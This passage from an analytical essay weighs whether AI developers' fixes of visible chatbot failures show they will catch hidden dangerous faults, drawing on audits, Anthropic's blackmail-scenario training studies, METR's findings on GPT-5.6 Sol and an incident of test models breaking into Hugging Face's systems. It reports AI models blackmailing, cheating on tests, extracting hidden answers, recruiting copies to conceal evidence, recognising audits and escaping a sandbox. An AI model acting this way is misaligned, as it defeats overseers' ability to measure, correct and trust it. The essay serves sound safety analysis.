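This is a good record, but it supports a narrower policy than releasing a model to the public and watching what happens. The users were OpenAI's own employees, and the company could stop the model at any time. OpenAI also designed the safeguards with the replayed situations in mind, so the results may not carry over to new kinds of misbehavior.

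According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the 2025 statement seemed to subtly favor releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He also accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. The company had released GPT-2 in stages over several months, which looks much like the iterative deployment it now recommends.

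The statement is more cautious than Brundage's summary suggests. It says that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialized, and that OpenAI might restrict a dangerous model to trusted users or release only its outputs. But it relies on a separate framework for the difficult decisions. That framework is mainly about severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it would not have stopped the April update to GPT-4o. Brundage's worry is therefore most relevant to failures that look minor before release.

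OpenAI also relies on several layers of defense, so that a failure has to get past all of them. If four checks each miss a fifth of all faults independently, only 0.2⁴, or about one in 600, get through. But if one fault in ten is of a kind that none of the checks tests for, at least one in ten gets through, however many similar checks the company adds. OpenAI was close to that position in April 2025, when only the testers noticed the flattery, through their impressions of the model.

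### The argument from slow adoption

Gradual improvement would not help much if companies immediately put each new system in charge of something dangerous. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that they mostly won't. It compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them.

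Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They looked at about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop, partly because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing. On this view, people will find many of AI's faults in fairly unimportant uses. Narayanan and Kapoor give Sydney as an example of a failure that seems obvious in hindsight but that nobody caught in testing, and add that fortunately the application was not highly consequential.

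Their own example of a hospital tool makes the argument less comforting. The company Epic built software to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and it looked accurate in internal tests. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which partly gave away the answer. In real hospitals, the tool missed two thirds of cases. Even in a field as cautious as medicine, people discovered the fault only after hospitals had begun using the tool on patients.

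People can also use chatbots for high-stakes purposes without any institution adopting them. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that users had begun to bring very private problems to the chatbot, which had been less common a year earlier. A teenager can start a conversation about suicide with a chatbot at home, while a hospital would want evidence before using one to counsel suicidal patients.

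Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that many people use AI without using it much. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. This is a fair point about the economy, but it is less relevant to someone in a mental health crisis, for whom a single long conversation may matter a great deal.

Their other answer is that governments can regulate dangerous uses as they appear. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up society's preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." He recommends making society more resilient to failures that nobody prevents. Circuit breakers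 are a good model for this, provided that society can recover from the first failure.

### Leike's argument from recent progress

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, makes a more technical case in *Alignment is not solved*, published on January 22, 2026, with the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. Leike had been nervous in early 2025, when developers were using much more reinforcement learning and several of the resulting models cheated on programming tests or lied. He wrote a memo about it to colleagues, but by the end of the year he thought the memo had not held up.

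Leike's main evidence comes from automated audits. One AI system puts the model being tested into difficult situations, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave, and another judges the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better on these audits than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Leike concludes that developers can manage such problems with fairly simple changes to training, but concedes that the audits are very imperfect.

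These results could be misleading if the models recognized that they were being audited. Leike responds that Anthropic found a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 more likely to suspect it was being tested. When the company removed that data, the model became less aware of being tested and also behaved better. This is reassuring about Opus 4.5, because a model that had behaved well only because it suspected a test should have behaved worse. Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models, and OpenAI has since reported more frequent test awareness in GPT-6 Astra.

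Models' behavior can also improve more slowly than their capabilities. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models have also become better aligned, but argues that the improvement is not enough for the higher stakes. Expected harm is roughly the number of opportunities for misbehavior, times the rate of misbehavior, times the average damage. If a new model misbehaves half as often but each incident does three times the damage, the expected harm rises by half, even if usage stays the same.

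In the longer term, Leike hopes that nobody will have to align a superhuman system directly. Developers would only need to build a model that they have reason to trust and that is as good as people at alignment research. Humans could still read and check its work, and it would then help with aligning superhuman systems. He thinks such a model is close, because by early 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the research code at Anthropic, where a year earlier people had written most of the code by hand.

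One reader replied to the post that this would remove an important safeguard of ordinary science. Human researchers make different mistakes and catch one another's, while many copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Leike had suggested asking models to replicate important findings many times. That would expose chance results, but it could repeat an error of judgment that the copies share. Using models from different companies might help, though they learn from much of the same text. Human researchers would still have to check the parts where judgment matters most.

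Leike admits that current methods depend on people being able to understand what a model writes and does. He also says that Anthropic spent much of 2025 on hard tasks with no clear right answer, without making much progress. Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, also thinks that most current models are pretty well aligned, but in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) he takes less comfort from this than Leike does and remains very worried about future models.

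### How far fixes carry over to new situations

Leike's confidence in simple fixes depends on whether a model that learns to behave well in one situation also behaves well in others. The most detailed evidence is in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, by Jonathan Kutasov and colleagues, which studied how willing Claude was to blackmail engineers or commit similar misconduct in fictional scenarios.

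The researchers first considered why Claude did this. Almost all of its safety training had been ordinary chats, but in the scenarios it was using tools and acting on its own. They think Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AI characters in such stories tend to do. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

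They then compared the kinds of training data described earlier. Training on 85 million tokens (words or parts of words) of examples in which the model explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate of misconduct to about 1%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users about their own dilemmas reduced it to the same rate with only 3 million tokens.

The quality of that advice mattered. Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%.

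Training on documents can also help, even if they contain no conversations. The researchers trained a model on texts about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from this kind of training also survived later reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning was itself meant to make the model harmless, so the test was fairly gentle.

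Anthropic's released models show what can happen when a fix is too narrow. The company trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. Leike cites the near-zero rate since Sonnet 4.5 as evidence that simple fixes work, but Sonnet 4.5's own rate is partly the result of training on close copies of the test. His broader audits are better evidence, and Sonnet 4.5 did perform better in them than earlier models.

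In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report encouraging results on faults that researchers already know how to measure. They had Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten such faults, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained the target model for about half an hour on a single processor. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the automated researchers had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic cautions that such audits only approximate real misbehavior, and that the study did not check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

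In December 2026 Lindsey was less encouraging, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He was making a general judgment while explaining why his team's research is needed, and he did not report an experiment comparable to Kutasov's. But he was writing seven months after Kutasov, with experience of newer and more capable models. His judgment also fits the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues had to try many sets of data to find a few that carried over well, and most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models.

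Even the successful methods would not have fixed every fault in the table. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect them to stop a model from exploiting a faulty reward if its training encourages this. Calculator hacking is one such fault, and the flattery and the goblins also came from rewards that favored the wrong answers. Better examples of good behavior might have weakened those habits, but OpenAI would still have had to find and change the rewards responsible.

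## Whether corrected failures are evidence about hidden ones

All five of these faults are known only because people noticed them. It is unclear whether fixing them is a reason to expect that people will notice the next dangerous fault in time. Writers on AI risk already disagreed about this after Bing's chatbot launched in 2023, although they mostly agreed about what it had done.

### What observers concluded from Sydney

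In *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk*, written for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton took the calmer view that Bing was a badly tested product, not the kind of misaligned AI that worried him most. He compared its launch to that of Assassin's Creed Unity, a 2014 video game famous for its bugs. He feared catastrophes from systems that have goals and plan how to achieve them. Such a system would have reason to protect itself and gain power, because both would help it succeed whatever its goal was. Hilton thought inadequate training explained Bing's threats better than a goal did.

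Hilton also guessed that companies would become more careful as their systems became more dangerous. If so, the careless release of a fairly harmless chatbot is poor evidence of how they would treat a dangerous one. But he thought the release showed that companies in a race may release systems before they are ready, which would matter a great deal if someone built a dangerous system without realizing it.

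Holden Karnofsky, in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, similarly suspected that Bing was acting out a kind of story it had seen before, and that more of the right training might easily fix it. But it disturbed him that nobody had a clear explanation for the behavior. A developer can spend huge sums training a network and then have to speculate about why it is polite or hostile. Karnofsky expected Bing to become less strange, and warned that this "might even provide false reassurance".

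Bing became less strange, and Microsoft seems never to have published a full diagnosis. Karnofsky's point also weakens Hilton's argument, because Hilton relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained Bing to conclude that it had no dangerous goals. The guess was probably right, but a developer with a more capable model would want better grounds for ruling out such goals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are harsher in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AI companies with NASA, whose engineers investigated the 1967 fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts and traced it to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. Six of the seven crews that NASA later sent to land on the moon landed there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies just retrain a model until the bad behavior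 becomes rare. Another page of the supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, adds that having warning signs is very different from having something to do about them.

The goblin investigation, which OpenAI published later, is a partial counterexample. The company found and removed a reward that favored the word, but it didn't explain what that reward had changed inside the network. The habit was also very easy to count.

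Gwern objects to the idea of waiting for a "warning shot", a failure that alarms people without doing much harm. Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened, so someone who already thinks the danger is exaggerated can treat it as a minor bug, or even as proof of safety. Similarly, some people see the occasions in the Cold War when commanders almost launched nuclear weapons as evidence of how close the world came to disaster, while others see them as evidence that the system worked.

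Gwern expects early AI failures to be especially easy to dismiss because weak systems fail clumsily. A threat from a small child is funny because the child can't carry it out and will almost certainly grow up to be a normal adult. Sydney's threats were funny because it couldn't carry them out either, but nobody could be sure it would develop into something harmless. Before many industrial accidents, people see small failures without consequences, get used to them and take larger risks, a process called normalization of deviance. Gwern thinks constant patching has the same effect on how people view chatbots.

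This is a good account of how people react, but some near misses are less ambiguous than others, because an investigator can ask what prevented the harm. If a safeguard stopped a capable system, the event is some evidence that the safeguard works. Sydney did little harm mainly because Bing could only write text, and that protection disappears once a company gives a similar model tools. Gwern also goes too far in claiming that the patches fixed no fundamental issue, since later training made hostility like Sydney's much rarer, even if nobody fully explained it.

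### Weighing the evidence with invented numbers

An event is evidence for one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely under the first. Suppose someone is undecided between two hypotheses. Under the first, dangerous faults show early, through milder signs that people can recognize. Under the second, dangerous faults begin silently. Bayes' rule gives the new odds as

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if faults show early) / P(evidence if faults begin silently)

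If dangerous faults show early, we would very probably see public failures that companies then fix, say with probability 0.9. We would probably also see them if dangerous faults don't show early, say with probability 0.8, because chatbots would still have plenty of ordinary, visible faults and companies would still want to fix the embarrassing ones. Starting from even odds, seeing such failures raises the probability that dangerous faults show early from 50% to about 53% (odds of 9 to 8).

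Now suppose auditors look specifically for hidden faults and find none. The probability of this result might be 0.8 if dangerous faults show early, since companies would already have found and fixed most of them, and 0.3 if dangerous faults are hidden at first. The odds that they show early then rise to 3 to 1.

| Evidence | Probability if dangerous faults show early | Probability if they begin silently | Resulting chance that they show early |
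|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 50% |
| Public failures that companies fixed | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| The same, then a clean audit | 0.8 | 0.3 | 75% |
| The same, then an audit that finds a hidden fault | 0.2 | 0.7 | 24% |

One clean audit shifts the odds more than eight independent public corrections would, because the audit could easily have gone the other way. Five independent corrections would raise the chance from 50% to about 64%, but the five episodes are not independent. They all became public because the behavior was odd enough to notice.

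People who disagree about the episodes mostly disagree about the 0.8. An optimist might think that companies could fix visible faults this well only if they understood their models fairly thoroughly, in which case dangerous faults would rarely start silently. Lowering the 0.8 to 0.45 would raise the result from 53% to 67%, but such a low figure is hard to defend because the evidence on how far alignment training carries over to new situations is mixed. A pessimist might think that training against visible faults hides others. If that made a record of successful fixes slightly more likely under the second hypothesis than under the first, say 0.9 against 0.8, the record would lower the chance to 47%.

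A clean audit is weaker evidence if models can recognize one and behave well during it. The probability of a clean result despite silent faults might then be 0.7 instead of 0.3, and the probability that there are no silent faults after a clean audit would be 56% instead of 75%.

### The selection effect

The two probabilities for public failures are close because of a selection effect. A fault enters the public record only if somebody sees it, recognizes it as a fault and reports it. If a group of chatbots has 50 conspicuous faults and companies fix them all, the record will show 50 failures and 50 corrections, whether the chatbots have 5 hidden faults or 500.

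John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He accepts that people can probably fix problems they can see and work on repeatedly. If so, an AI catastrophe would most likely come from a problem for which that process fails. A company's success in fixing visible problems would then be no reason to expect it to fix that one.

The process of noticing and correcting failures can break down without any deception by the AI, because some harms appear too slowly for people to notice in time. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, but no short laboratory test would have shown what decades of exposure did to people. The delusions that some ChatGPT users developed over weeks resemble this on a much smaller scale.

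Sometimes the observer doesn't know enough to recognize a danger. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder from manure, coal and brimstone and sees only a harmless ritual. One AI adviser could tell him that the powder will explode, and another that the ritual lets people see distant places, and he has no easy way to find out which is right. Asking an AI what to look for therefore helps only if he already has reason to trust it.

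Other goals are hard to measure. Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who contrasts persuading someone with helping them figure out what is true. A developer can improve a model's persuasiveness by trial and error, because the developer can easily see whether people change their minds. Seeing whether their beliefs improved is much harder. OpenAI had this problem when it rewarded GPT-4o for answers that users liked.

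Wentworth considers the objection that his argument proves too much, because organizations constantly reward people for hiding problems and humanity has survived. He replies that humanity was hard to destroy with the means available in the twentieth century. His conclusion therefore depends on future systems being far more dangerous than a faulty chatbot, a separate claim that the five episodes can't settle.

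He also tends to treat the process as either working or failing, though many cases fall in between. Governments eventually phased out leaded gasoline, but only after it had done enormous harm. A researcher who suspects a problem that develops slowly can sometimes design a faster test for it, as Chandra and colleagues tried to do for delusions with simulated conversations.

Hubinger applies the selection argument to more recent models. The misaligned models that developers have found so far were easy to catch because they wrote down their bad reasoning and misbehaved openly, in artificial scenarios that researchers could build. He uses a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah, in which making AI safe might be as hard as building a steam engine, running the Apollo program, or resolving P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. If developers only have to train away faults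 they can easily detect, Hubinger puts the task at the steam-engine level and expects them to succeed. He thinks they have little evidence against the Apollo level, because they have not yet had to judge work too complex for people to check.

Hubinger lowers his estimate of a particular risk when good news bears on it. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from models that become misaligned through pretraining alone at 5% to 10%. Developers then trained much larger models, which tested that idea, and the problem didn't appear. By late 2025 he had lowered the figure to between 1% and 5%. He did not lower his estimate of 20% to 25% for the danger he considered most likely, which comes from training models to pursue goals over long periods. Developers had barely begun that kind of training, so their successes elsewhere did not test it.

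### Estimating how many faults remain

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to count animals they can't see. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked. The same arithmetic can estimate how many faults a model has if two groups search for them separately.

Suppose auditors find 20 faults, users find 15, and 12 faults are on both lists. The auditors found 12 of the users' 15, or 80%. If they also found 80% of all the faults, their 20 implies a total of

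N = (20 × 15) / 12 = 25

The two groups together found 23 different faults (20 + 15 − 12) out of an estimated 25, so about two remain. This estimate depends on every fault being equally easy to find and on the groups searching independently.

Neither assumption is safe for chatbots. Suppose 10 faults are so obvious that both groups always find them, and another 25 are subtle. The auditors find 10 of the subtle faults and the users find 5, with 2 in common, as we would expect by chance. The lists again contain 20 and 15 faults with 12 on both, but the true total is 35, and 12 faults remain unfound instead of two. If 11 faults are obvious, the same lists are consistent with a total of 47.

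The overlap also grows if auditors read users' complaints and then test for the same problems, as they should. This makes the auditors seem more thorough than they are. Faults that neither group can find don't affect the lists, so the estimate would still be 25 even if there were a hundred of them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a related difficulty in measuring how often models cheat on its tests. It built an automated monitor and estimated how much the monitor missed by testing it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. AISI still treats its counts as lower bounds, which is sensible because the cases people find are probably easier to detect than the rest.

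A developer can better estimate hidden failures by looking at more than behavior. Auditors and users both look mainly at what a model does, so both could miss problems in a model that behaves well while being watched. Hubinger favors also examining what happens inside the network, since a more capable model may be better at acting well in a test but not clearly better at keeping the relevant thoughts out of its own processing.

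He also recommends "model organisms", models in which researchers deliberately create a fault. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can measure how often audits find it. If auditors miss 3 of 10 planted faults, that gives some basis for the 0.3 in the earlier example. But a fault people know how to plant may be easier to find than one nobody has thought of.

### The optimists' replies

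In *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier objects to their use of the chatbot Sydney as an example of AI developing in alien ways. She points out that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by then, and that open hostility like Sydney's was "vanishingly rare". She finds it unconvincing to base an argument for future danger on a fault in an early system without mentioning that developers now have a reasonably good solution.

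If Sydney's appearance counts as evidence that developers can't control their models, its near disappearance has to count as evidence against that. Collier claims little more than this, and she agrees that methods that worked on a relatively small model from 2023 may not work on more capable and independent systems.

Collier's larger argument, which resembles OpenAI's, is that if progress is continuous, developers will have more than one chance to get things right. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that a weaker system's failed attempt to take over would provide some useful information, but no experience with a system strong enough to succeed. A reader objects that this reply assumes a good deal without saying so.

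Both sides can be right about how many chances developers get, because there may be many tries with weaker systems but only one with the first system that could take over. Gradual progress would make the earlier tries more informative, unless a model begins to behave differently once it could take over.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a defense of iteration written in response to Wentworth, tries to work out what success would require. It starts with a fairly powerful AI that people more or less control and that accepts correction in situations like those in its training, then asks whether careful iteration could produce an AI that accepts correction everywhere. The author calls the post "somewhat rambling and unsatisfying" and thinks an attempt to build a superintelligence of this kind would probably fail.

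Leike is optimistic because simple fixes have worked well, but he writes in *Alignment is not solved* that aligning models people can no longer understand would feel like improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

### Why agents are a harder case

Most chatbot failures reached a person as text, which the person could often ignore. An agent can act before anyone reads what it is doing. The user may see only the finished work, and may be less inclined to look for faults if the result is good.

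OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions in about 0.25% of coding tasks, or 1 in 400. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives examples such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. If the rate were the same for every task, a person who gave the model 100 tasks would have about a 22% chance of at least one such action. Transformer doubts that OpenAI's advice to supervise the model will help much, because people who don't understand the code may notice a mistake only after the damage is done, and people want capable agents so they don't have to supervise them.

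Agents also work for longer, so they have more opportunities to go wrong. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the internal OpenAI model that posted its work publicly had earlier done the mathematics that led to the disproof of the 1946 Erdős unit distance conjecture.

Training may strengthen the connection. Hubinger's example is Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a business over a long period. Training models on such tasks would reward them for making money, and acquiring resources and influence helps with that. He argues that a model with its own long-term goals would have a reason to behave well until release, so that its developers would not change those goals. None of the five chatbot episodes involved anything like this, so correcting them is especially weak evidence about it.

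METR, a nonprofit that assesses how capable and dangerous AI models are, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. On June 26, 2026, METR reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in a test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

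The cheating made it hard to measure what the model could do. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

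METR nevertheless found the episode reassuring in one respect. OpenAI had avoided training the model against its written reasoning, which could have taught it to conceal its intentions. OpenAI had also monitored its employees' use of the model and told METR about incidents. Since these practices had revealed cheating and concealment, METR thought they would probably reveal more dangerous tendencies too. METR added that it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

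Detected cheating shows that a model misbehaves, but also that the monitoring can catch it. If detected cheating later falls, the model may have improved or the monitoring may have stopped working. A developer could help to distinguish these by showing which change in training caused the fall and by checking the model's internal activity. METR says that outsiders can't settle the matter with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the company's systems.

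The selection effect also weakens METR's reassurance. Catching fairly open misbehavior shows only that the monitoring works on misbehavior of that kind. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and nobody can count the attempts that succeeded. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

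In OpenAI's results, its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had fewer serious flags but mentioned being tested more often. This was uncomfortably close to what METR had described.

The problem probably extends beyond OpenAI. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, one of several changes that make them harder to oversee.

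However, the most serious agent failure of the year was not entirely silent. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing internally had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hilton had guessed that companies would take more care with more dangerous systems. OpenAI did take more care, pausing some of its work and delaying Astra, but only after the failure.

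According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's later investigation found that an internal team had seen related behavior about a month before a security alert in late June. The company also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around their restrictions, much as it had rewarded flattery and goblins. It conceded that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

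Of the two hypotheses in the calculation, this incident favors the first, since a dangerous fault appeared early. It is much less encouraging about whether people correct such faults in time, because the staff on call in June investigated the alert, traced it to the agents, and decided that the test could continue.
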